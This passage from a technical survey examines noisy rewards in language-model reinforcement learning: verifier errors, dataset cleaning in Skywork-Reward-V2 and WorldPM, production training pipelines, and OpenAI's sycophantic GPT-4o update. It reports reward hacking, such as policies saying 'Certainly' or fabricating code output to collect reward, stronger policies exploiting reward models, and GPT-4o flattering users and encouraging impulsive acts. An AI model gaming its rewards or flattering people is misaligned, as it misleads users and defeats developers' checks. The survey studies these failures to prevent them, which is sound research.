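Accepting wrong answers was far more harmful. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. A model can say "Certainly" and still solve the problem, but saying the word is enough to get the reward, so training doesn't push it to improve further. With the "python" error, the models learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the reasoning they needed.

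Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome by measuring how often the feature appears in the untrained model's responses and the average true advantage of the responses that contain it, which they call conditional advantage. When conditional advantage is negative, common features lead to collapse and rare ones tend to disappear during training. A positive conditional advantage usually leads to a plateau, because the policy learns the feature alongside correct behavior.

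The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the truth, and the model's accuracy stopped improving early. When the researchers narrowed the range to allow errors on only one side of the truth, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse.

Using an accurate verifier for one step in every ten largely fixed the plateaus. Preventing collapse required one step in every two.

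Human feedback can produce the same kind of error. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers favored broken links, which a policy can add to almost any response.

### How much depends on Qwen

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. If Qwen's pretraining makes it unusually tolerant of wrong rewards, much of the evidence for tolerance may not apply to other models. Researchers disagree about why random rewards help Qwen in particular.

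Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to ratio clipping. With a typical limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Random updates would otherwise cancel out, but clipping biases them toward tokens the model already prefers. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. As Gupta and Joshi summarize it, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and stronger models from other families also improve with random rewards.

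*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random or incorrect rewards activate memorized answers, and identifies network layers that appear to be involved.

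Contamination is a good reason to distrust MATH-500 results for Qwen, but it can't explain every case in which wrong rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. That model almost never wrote code, so the habit of writing Python can't be the general explanation either.

Rahman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that pretraining affects tolerance of wrong rewards, because they changed the pretraining. Their Llama models had learned wrong answer keys almost as quickly as correct ones, and on mathematics their reasoning often failed to support their answers even when those answers were right. The team therefore trained Llama3.2-3B-Base on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning with 70% of the keys wrong. The model improved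 on mathematics and on science questions outside its training domain. It made no meaningful progress when it was fine-tuned on the worked solutions without the extra pretraining. It made only modest gains when it had the extra pretraining but was fine-tuned on solutions without the reasoning.

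## Evidence from datasets of millions of comparisons

Most experiments on cleaning preference data used at most a few hundred thousand comparisons. Two projects from 2025 collected far more and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduced a series of public reward models, collected 40 million and found that more data hardly helped until people and language models had cleaned it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million for *WorldPM*. They first filtered forum votes but later gave up the assumption that the votes were noisy.

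### From 40 million comparisons to 26 million

The Skywork team gathered its comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of them.

The first stage of cleaning covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. Language models began by describing each comparison: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and a guideline for judging it. Annotators then checked a small share of the comparisons. They could use search engines and chatbots, and could have a chatbot run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. This produced a set of clean labels that grew over time. Each round had three steps:

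1. Train a reward model on labels from language models and test it on the clean labels.
2. For each clean comparison, retrieve similar unchecked ones. If the reward model gives the clean label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, retrieve eight. Otherwise retrieve $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A mistake therefore brings in eight new comparisons, and a correct answer with 90% confidence brings in one.
3. Ask several language models to label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt, and combine their answers.

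Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final dataset.

The second stage used no human labor. It relied on the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked labels. If the best model gave a recorded label more than a 50% chance, the label stood. Otherwise, language models judged the comparison again. A further check kept a label only if the model trained on human-checked labels and either the best model or the language models agreed with it. About 26 million comparisons remained. For an experimental version, the team also reversed labels in the discarded comparisons and trained on them.

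The team trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best one, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier public reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding the reversed comparisons raised the Llama model's average to 88.6. Cleaning doesn't explain the whole lead, since a model built on Qwen3-8B from the same comparisons averaged 79.3.

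### What each step added

To separate the effects of the steps, the Skywork team trained reward models on the data available after each round, with and without cleaning. These tests used an early version of the dataset with 16 million comparisons. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Treatment | Seed data | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Automatic filtering | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
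| Automatic filtering plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the eighth round, automatic filtering scored 2.0 points higher than no cleaning. Human guidance added another 4.8, and including the reversed labels added 4.0 more. The automatic version appears to have used the reward model from each round of the main pipeline, which had already learned from human-guided labels. If so, human work contributed more than the table shows.

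More data alone did little to improve the reward models. Adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons to the seed data produced a model no better than the one trained on the seed data alone. With cleaned data, 290,000 comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one. In another test, the team trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and one on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9, slightly below the best single-dataset model at 69.4.

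Reversing labels helped here, although it usually hurt in PrefCleanBench. The likely reason is that the Skywork team's filter was right more often. The team had people judge a random sample of the labels that different filters would reverse. People agreed with 92% of the reversals when the filter combined the two reward models from the first stage, and with 79% when it used only the best one. When the filter used either of two older public reward models, they agreed with 57% and 61%.

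These numbers fit the earlier estimate of when flipping labels is better than removing them. The final filter discarded about 35% of the data. If all the remaining labels were correct, flipping the discarded ones would beat removing them only if more than about 72% of them were wrong. The older reward models fall well short of that threshold, and the combined filter easily exceeds it. In the same check, people disagreed with 14% of the labels the combined filter kept. At that rate, the cleaned dataset would still contain about 3.6 million labels that a human checker would dispute.

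The human work helped mainly because annotators looked things up. In a test limited to the first round, the seed reward model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when annotators also had the descriptions and guidelines, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and chatbots. The gain to 71.4 could be due to chance, because the three groups labeled different subsets, and reward models trained on those subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points.

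Human labels can therefore be noisy too. When the team relabeled its human-checked comparisons by other methods, people without chatbot help reproduced 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone reproduced 75% and 63%, and language models with human guidance and retrieved examples reproduced 93% and 84%. This comparison favors methods that resemble the original procedure, in which annotators also used language models.

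Annotators can't settle a difference in taste by looking things up. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons, discarded those they couldn't decide, and followed a written guideline instead of their own preferences. The team acknowledges that this approach may lose minority views.

### Modified losses on a 27-billion-parameter model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also provides a little evidence on changing the loss instead of the data. It compares the team's earlier reward model, based on Gemma-2-27B, with two variants made by other developers. The original averaged 71.2 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for LDL-Reward and 65.0 for QRM. Both variants beat the original by less than a point on RewardBench, the oldest of the benchmarks.

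The Skywork team cautions that this result applies only to one series of models and may not hold for other modifications. The result is also weak evidence about noise correction, because neither variant uses a flip-rate correction like rDPO's. The best earlier public model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, did use a modified loss. Still, the difference between the original and LDL-Reward is far smaller than the 10.8 points the full cleaning procedure gained by the eighth round.

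### Forum votes and the case against filtering

Wang and colleagues built comparisons for *WorldPM* from votes on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. They paired two replies to the same post and labeled the one with more net votes as better. Suspecting that many votes were noise, they removed pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored the less popular reply higher. They tested this filter on 800,000 pairs each from Quora and StackExchange, training 7-billion-parameter preference models with and without it. PPE, one of the benchmarks in the table, has one part based on human votes and another on problems with known answers.

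| Benchmark | Quora | Quora, filtered | StackExchange | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| PPE, known answers | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Filtering raised the average by 9.4 points on Quora but by only 0.8 on StackExchange. The team attributes the difference to StackExchange's stricter moderation. They then filtered 2 million StackExchange pairs with two reward models of about 70 billion parameters. Each filter added a little over one point, and requiring both models to agree added no more than using the better one alone.

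Another test changed the team's view of the filter. They grouped StackExchange pairs by the reward model's score gap and trained a separate model on each group. Models trained on pairs the filter removed chose the right response on only 35 to 36% of PPE's problems with known answers. Reversing their choices would give 64 to 65%, about the same as models trained on the pairs the filter kept. The models trained on removed pairs had therefore learned the same pattern in reverse, as had those trained on the most suspect labels in Anthropic's data.

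Wang and colleagues concluded that filtering data with an old reward model makes a new model copy the old one's judgments. They instead treated contradictory votes as real preferences and let a larger model learn what the votes have in common. They trained the main *WorldPM* models, which have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 15 million StackExchange pairs without this filter.

That conclusion is reasonable for matters of taste but less convincing when a question has a right answer. A model trained on the removed votes ranks the wrong response higher about two times in three, so those votes mislead about correctness, whatever the voters wanted. In both StackExchange experiments, filtering raised the score on known answers by about two points and the score on human votes by less than one point.

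The gain from filtering was slightly larger with 2 million pairs than with 800,000, and the team did not report a filtered run with 15 million pairs or a 72-billion-parameter model. The experiments therefore don't show that filtering becomes unnecessary as datasets grow.

### Whether more data can replace cleaner data

More data can make up for random errors, but returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured this by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the truth. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward that this selection could reach rose approximately as

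$$a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would bring it only to 4.34.

The same formula fit well when random choice under the Bradley–Terry model reversed 33.6% of the labels. The good fit means that the curve kept its shape, but it could still be lower than the curve for clean labels. When 20% of labels are flipped uniformly at random, it takes 2.8 noisy labels to replace one clean label. The formula then implies that the loss at 300,000 comparisons is about 14% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

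In *WorldPM*'s smaller experiments, increasing the number of unfiltered StackExchange pairs from 800,000 to 2 million raised the average score from 71.7 to 72.4, while filtering the 800,000 pairs instead raised it to 72.5. Differences this small could be chance, but they suggest that filtering can help as much as adding more than a million pairs.

More data can also correct some of a reward model's mistakes. Early in *WorldPM*'s training, the models relied heavily on reply length. They predicted 82% of the votes correctly when the longer reply had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy rose steadily on votes for the shorter reply and did not fall on votes for the longer one. The votes contained enough counterexamples for the models to learn that longer replies aren't always better.

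The benefits of scale in *WorldPM* also depended on what the test measured. More votes made models of every size better at spotting deliberately flawed responses. On problems with known answers, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't lower the loss at any size. Wang and colleagues suspect that those tests reward long or heavily formatted answers, which their models had learned to value less. Adjusting for style improved the largest model's results, but more data still didn't help.

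StackExchange votes probably scaled better than the Skywork team's uncleaned data because they come from one moderated community, while the Skywork pool mixes dozens of sources with different standards. In early experiments that the team describes as understudied, mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial features such as text format.

Training on a large set of noisy votes can also improve a model that is later fine-tuned on a small set of careful labels. Wang and colleagues took their 72-billion-parameter model, already trained on votes, and fine-tuned it on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons labeled by trained annotators. It reached 77.2% accuracy on PPE's mathematics problems, compared with 69.9% when fine-tuning started from an ordinary language model. With 800,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, pretraining on votes helped less, raising accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%.

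Some developers still choose small datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, used 82,000 comparisons for its reward model. Part of the data pairs a good response from a weaker language model with a deliberately bad one from a stronger model. This method sets the label when the pair is created, so it avoids rater error as long as each model writes the kind of response it was asked for.

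### Results for trained policies

The Skywork team and Wang and colleagues both measured gains from cleaning in reward-model scores. Neither team reports training the same large policy on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same data, which would directly test whether cleaning helps.

The Skywork team did use its reward models in reinforcement learning. The table shows each policy's average score on four benchmarks of open-ended requests.

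| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork reward model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork reward model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new 8-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than a much larger old one. But the old models were trained on about 80,000 comparisons, and the new ones had cleaner data and over 300 times as much of it, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from cleaning.

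A higher score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a better policy. The older 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the new 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.4, yet the new model produced the better policy in both cases. Their averages on all seven benchmarks, 71.2 for the older model and 77.8 for the new one, were in the same order as the quality of their policies.

In *WorldPM*, the team trained a larger policy, QwQ-32B, with GRPO. They compared two 72-billion-parameter preference models, both fine-tuned on the company's own data, but only one had first been trained on forum votes. With that model, the policy scored 1.1 to 7.9 points higher on five internal benchmarks, and its score on the public benchmark Arena Hard rose from 91.1 to 93.1. This is good evidence that unfiltered votes can be useful, but the team did not test filtered votes.

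## How production post-training differs from the experiments

Most experiments with noise corrections are far smaller than commercial training runs. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents across about a million environments, each consisting of a task, some tools and a way to grade the result. Big runs use more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. Beam, an October 2026 model from Reflection AI, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs.

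GSM8K, the dataset used for many of the correction results, has 7,473 training problems. The noise-corrected GRPO experiments sampled five responses per problem, so one pass through the dataset produces about 37,000 attempts, less than 0.04% of Beam's total.

For some models, reinforcement learning now takes more GPU time than pretraining. Lambert gives these figures, of which those for Inkling 2 Small are partly estimated:

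| Model | Pretraining GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

GPU-hours exaggerate reinforcement learning's share of the actual arithmetic, because the processors spend much of their time generating responses, which uses them less fully.

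The structure of production training matters more than its size, because it breaks assumptions on which the corrections depend. Size alone is no reason to expect a correction to fail, since more samples average out random errors and a larger run may therefore need less correction. The largest experiments so far don't reproduce the structure of production training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cleaned millions of comparisons but tested the resulting reward models on small policies, and the BIRD runs with up to 685 billion parameters used a single kind of task.

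### Many rewards in one run

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the first stage of reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. This stage mixed automatic checks with rewards based on human preferences and sent each response to the verifier or reward model for its environment. Each update used 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even the training set for the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano covers seven kinds of task and 93,244 examples.

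Noise-corrected GRPO assumes one false positive rate and one false negative rate for all responses. Suppose that unit tests grade half the responses, with a false positive rate of 0.02, and a language-model judge grades the other half, with a false positive rate of 0.40. Both have a false negative rate of 0.10. The correct multipliers would be 1.14 for the unit tests and 2.0 for the judge. Pooling the rates gives 1.45 for both, so the judged tasks have as little influence relative to the unit-tested ones as they would with no correction. Separate rates would restore the balance, but they would also double the effect of every mistake the judge makes.

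The formula also assumes that the reward is 0 or 1. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a reward that combines rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write out a judgment. The team considers rules precise but narrow, scoring models consistent but easy to exploit, and written judgments harder to exploit but more variable. A single pair of flip rates can't describe the errors in such a combination.

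Rescaling could be useful when a noisy reward competes with an accurate one. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes a reward that includes a length penalty, weighted at 0.25 for most of training. If verifier errors shrink the average reward difference between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7, the penalty has the same influence as a weight of 0.36 would with a perfect verifier. This pushes the model toward shorter reasoning than the developers intended. Dividing only the correctness reward by 0.7 would fix the problem. Lowering the penalty's weight to 0.175 would also fix it, and a developer might do that after seeing the answers get too short, without knowing anything about the verifier.

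Multiplying the reward by a constant has little effect unless another term, such as a KL penalty, competes with it, and some production-style recipes have no KL penalty. For instance, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained that model without one.

Mixing tasks may offer some protection against reward hacking, since a trick that exploits one grader usually gets no reward from the others. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all environments at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), however, NVIDIA moved software engineering to a separate stage because those tasks were so slow, and did RLHF after that stage.

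### Error rates that change during training

A correction that uses error rates measured before training assumes that those rates stay the same during training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) contradicts this assumption. It reports that more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Reward models that reason before judging reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so NVIDIA built a larger one from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

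Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and 90% of wrong answers that use a certain persuasive phrase. If 5% of wrong answers contain the phrase when the developer measures the error rates, the false positive rate is 14%. If training raises that share to half, the false positive rate rises to 50%. The original measurement gives a multiplier of 1.32, but the new rates call for 2.5. Updating the multiplier would only reinforce the phrase more strongly.

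*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this kind of change by comparing the judge that supplies the reward with a panel of judges from other model families. It counts a disagreement as exploitation when only the training judge favors the response. Even with a stronger judge, evaluators that followed a rubric (a checklist of criteria) preferred the trained model, while evaluators without one preferred the model as it was before training. A judge can apply every item on a checklist correctly and still reward a worse answer if the checklist omits something important.

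The training reward does not reliably show whether this is happening. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. The training reward kept rising while the reward on held-out tasks fell behind. The same verifier scored both, so the gap probably reflects overfitting during 13 passes through the data. Both rewards included partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, so neither measured correctness alone.

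Error rates can also rise because developers change the mix of problems. Microsoft AI keeps problems that its model solves between 10 and 80% of the time, since easier and harder ones provide little signal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong. As the model improves, it might solve 665 of the 950 correctly keyed problems more than 80% of the time, so the filter drops them and 285 remain. If the model gives the wrong answer in the key often enough for 30 of the 50 miskeyed problems to stay, and too rarely for the other 20, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 9.5%.

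### One reward for a long task

A GSM8K answer takes a few lines, but NVIDIA's software engineering specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra could take up to 200 turns and generate up to 192,000 tokens in training before hidden tests returned a single reward of 0 or 1. Microsoft AI gives every token in such an attempt the same credit. Wrongly rewarding a failed attempt therefore reinforces every step in it, and even a correct reward reinforces any useless steps along the way. A flip rate measures only errors in the final reward, not which steps deserved credit.

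NVIDIA acknowledges that the final reward can "sometimes wrongly reward or penalize trajectories", meaning whole attempts. Its remedies address particular cases by excluding unfinished attempts from the update and penalizing the specific tokens in a malformed tool call.

Long tasks also mean that each update averages over fewer rewards. The agent specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super had up to two hours per attempt, and each update used 1,024 attempts instead of the 8,192 in the general stage. With an eighth as many rewards, the random error in that average is about 2.8 times as large. Experiments on short math problems may therefore understate how much random errors harm agents.

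A crash in the software environment can make an attempt fail even when the model has made no mistake. If the chance of a crash is 0.1% per turn, a 10-turn attempt fails this way 1% of the time and a 200-turn attempt 18% of the time. Counting crashes as failures would teach the model to give up early. A constant false negative rate can't describe this error, because the error rate depends on how many turns the model takes.

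The GLM-5 team records why each attempt failed and discards attempts that ended in an environment crash. If more than half of a group remains, the team fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts; otherwise it drops the whole group. The team reports that this reduces "spurious reward noise" and makes training more stable, but gives no figures. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* instead assigns 0 to any response that its verifier can't grade and keeps it in the group. A 0 is reasonable if the model failed to produce a usable answer, but it is a false negative if the verifier failed to read a correct one.

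### Errors that carry over into later rounds

A noise correction adjusts the reward during an update. Production training often saves accepted responses and trains on them again later, without the reward or any correction to it.

Microsoft AI uses a method it calls self-distillation. It collects about a million reasoning traces from a reinforcement learning run, fine-tunes an earlier version of the model to imitate them, and resumes reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. The team used this method to recover from failed runs and to carry progress over to newer base models.

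The share of saved answers that are wrong depends heavily on how often the model solves the problem. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time has 48 right answers and 4 wrong ones accepted per 100 attempts, so 8% of the saved answers are wrong. If it is right 10% of the time, 8 right answers and 9 wrong ones are accepted, so more than half are wrong. The recorded success rate on that problem would be 17%, high enough to pass Microsoft AI's difficulty filter.

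Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might fear. Microsoft AI got similar results from fine-tuning on all traces and from fine-tuning only on those that reached the correct answer. It used only the successful traces because it had plenty of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, also kept traces regardless of correctness during part of fine-tuning. An honest attempt that ends in a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning, but a trace that was accepted because it fooled the verifier is more dangerous to imitate. Microsoft AI notes that developers can filter out such traces at this stage.

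### Specialists merged into one model

Many developers now train separate specialists and merge their abilities into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* each describe more than ten. In on-policy distillation, the final model, or student, writes a response. The specialist for that subject, or teacher, then assigns a probability to each token. In NVIDIA's version, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

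$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student and $c_t$ the text so far. Tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does become more likely.

This stage uses no verifier or reward model, so there are no rewards for a flip-rate correction to adjust. If a faulty judge has trained the chat specialist to flatter, the student learns to prefer flattering words, and developers have no reward to inspect or change.

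A correction therefore has to improve the specialists, and the improvement has to carry over when they are merged. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the student closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions. If a correction raised both teachers' scores by 5 points and the gains transferred at the same rates, the final model would gain 4.4 points on the first test and 0.8 on the second. A result measured on a specialist can greatly overstate the benefit to the released model.

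NVIDIA also repeated the cycle, training new teachers from the merged model and distilling again. If one teacher learned a behavior from a bad reward, the next set of teachers could start with it.

### Judges that share the policy's blind spots

The usual corrections assume that errors don't depend on who wrote the response, which is doubtful when the judge resembles the policy. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced separate reward models that output a score with the policy itself, which judges responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The report calls the scores "highly robust" but gives no error rates. *Kimi K2* (2025) also uses the model's judgments of its own outputs, combined with verifiable rewards.

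A model that has learned a false fact is likely both to state it and to accept it when judging. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of other models' wrong answers but half of the mistakes typical of the policy it grades. If those typical mistakes make up 60% of the policy's wrong answers, and the judge accepts 5% of the rest, the false positive rate during training is 32%, although a developer who tested the judge on other models' answers would expect 5%.

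Using another developer's model as the judge reduces the overlap in mistakes but may not remove it. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge mathematics and science answers when training Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning specialist. Nemotron had earlier learned from mathematical proofs written by the related DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Nemotron and its judge may share some mistakes.

Shared mistakes can also cause errors in a data filter. When Microsoft AI's strongest solver rarely matches an answer key, a judge compares the solver's most common answer with the key, without labels showing which is which. If the judge picks the solver's answer, Microsoft AI drops the problem. This should catch many wrong keys, but it will also drop some problems with correct keys when the solver and the judge make the same error. Dropping a problem is still safer than Online Label Refinement's approach of replacing its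 key, because a dropped problem can't reward a wrong answer.

### What developers disclose

Developers mostly describe repairs to their data, tasks and graders. Lambert similarly says in the lecture that the learning signal comes mostly from data engineering.

| Source | Measure | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Deletes later code history and blocks downloads, so that agents can't copy the official fix | Undeserved success |
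| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Checks that the format of reference answers suits the reward function | Rejected correct answers |
| Microsoft AI | Repeats error-prone data processing steps and takes a vote | Faulty questions and keys |
| *GLM-5* | Discards attempts that ended in an environment crash | Undeserved failure |
| *K2-Horizon* | Inspects successful benchmark attempts for reward hacking | Undeserved success |

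Reka, the developer of Reka Flash 3.1, removed math problems that rules can't easily check. Both Reka and Microsoft AI rewrote multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't earn the reward by guessing. Nearly all these measures address errors with an identifiable cause, which a flip-rate correction wouldn't fix.

No comparison of training with and without a noise correction appears in the post-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, in Microsoft AI's description of its science and mathematics training, or in the *GLM-5* sections on general and agent training. This list leaves out the reports on Olmo 3 and Kimi K3, and developers may have run tests that they never published. The closest comparison is Microsoft AI's test of fine-tuning with and without wrong answers, but it concerns which responses to imitate, not how to correct a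 reward.

Developers do publish controlled tests of other steps. NVIDIA reported that a brief round of fine-tuning before distillation raised Nemotron 3 Ultra's score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, from 35.3 to 46.7. But as *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* points out, most published recipes use a mixture of datasets and report only the combined effect. That project trained the model on five datasets separately and reported a confidence interval for each gain. Its software dataset raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. The runs updated only a small set of added weights, but they show that researchers can isolate the effect of one part of training on a model of this size.

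### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a reward going wrong in a commercial product is a noticeably sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it did not involve random mislabeling. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

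OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once and adjusts their relative weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

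Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance toward flattery by 0.08 points. Any one of them leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.12, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live trial, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so, like the new reward, it had the weakness of treating user approval as success. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI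 weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

A user who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up had probably liked it, so the rating was not the kind of error that a flip rate measures. The mistake was to treat that approval as evidence of a good answer. Because this mistake consistently favored flattering answers, collecting more ratings would only have measured users' liking for flattery more precisely.

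A flip-rate correction could have made matters worse. Suppose users approve of honest replies 60% of the time and flattering ones 75% of the time. Correcting for an assumed 20% rate of random flips changes these figures to 67% and 92%, which widens flattery's advantage from 15 percentage points to 25. Removing ratings that contradict the general pattern would also help flattery, because the users who disliked it would look unreliable.

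OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The company said it would change its evaluation and release decisions by adding tests for sycophancy, letting behavior or personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. Clean labels could in principle have corrected the reward as well, but only if the labelers had recognized excessive agreement as a fault, and OpenAI had not asked its testers to look for it.

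## What a test at production scale would have to show

No published experiment settles whether correcting noisy rewards improves models trained the way commercial ones are. El Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method and call for studies with bigger models and broader domains. The design below combines ideas from published proposals and is meant to avoid the weaknesses of earlier studies, but nobody has run all of it.

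### Five versions of the same run

| Version | Reward and settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Recorded rewards, usual settings | Starting point |
| Corrected | Rewards adjusted by the method under test | The claim |
| Retuned | Recorded rewards, new learning rate and KL penalty | Tests whether error rates matter |
| Better labels | The correction's budget spent on checking labels | Tests value for money |
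| Fully checked | Every label or answer key reviewed | Ceiling |

The most important comparison is between training with the correction and training without it but with a retuned learning rate and KL penalty, because a correction that multiplies every advantage by one constant does little that changing those two settings couldn't do. Both versions need the same number of tuning trials.

Suppose the five versions in the table reach 60%, 63%, 62.5%, 65% and 68% accuracy, in that order. Someone who ran only the first two would report a 3-point gain. The other three show that knowing the error rates added only half a point over retuning, and that spending the same money on labels would have added 5 points out of a possible 8.

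The better-labels version is a serious competitor because corrections need clean labels too. A developer could train on the checked answers instead of using them to measure error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how many checked answers an estimate needs. To get $J = 1-f_+-f_-$ within a relative error $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to check

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

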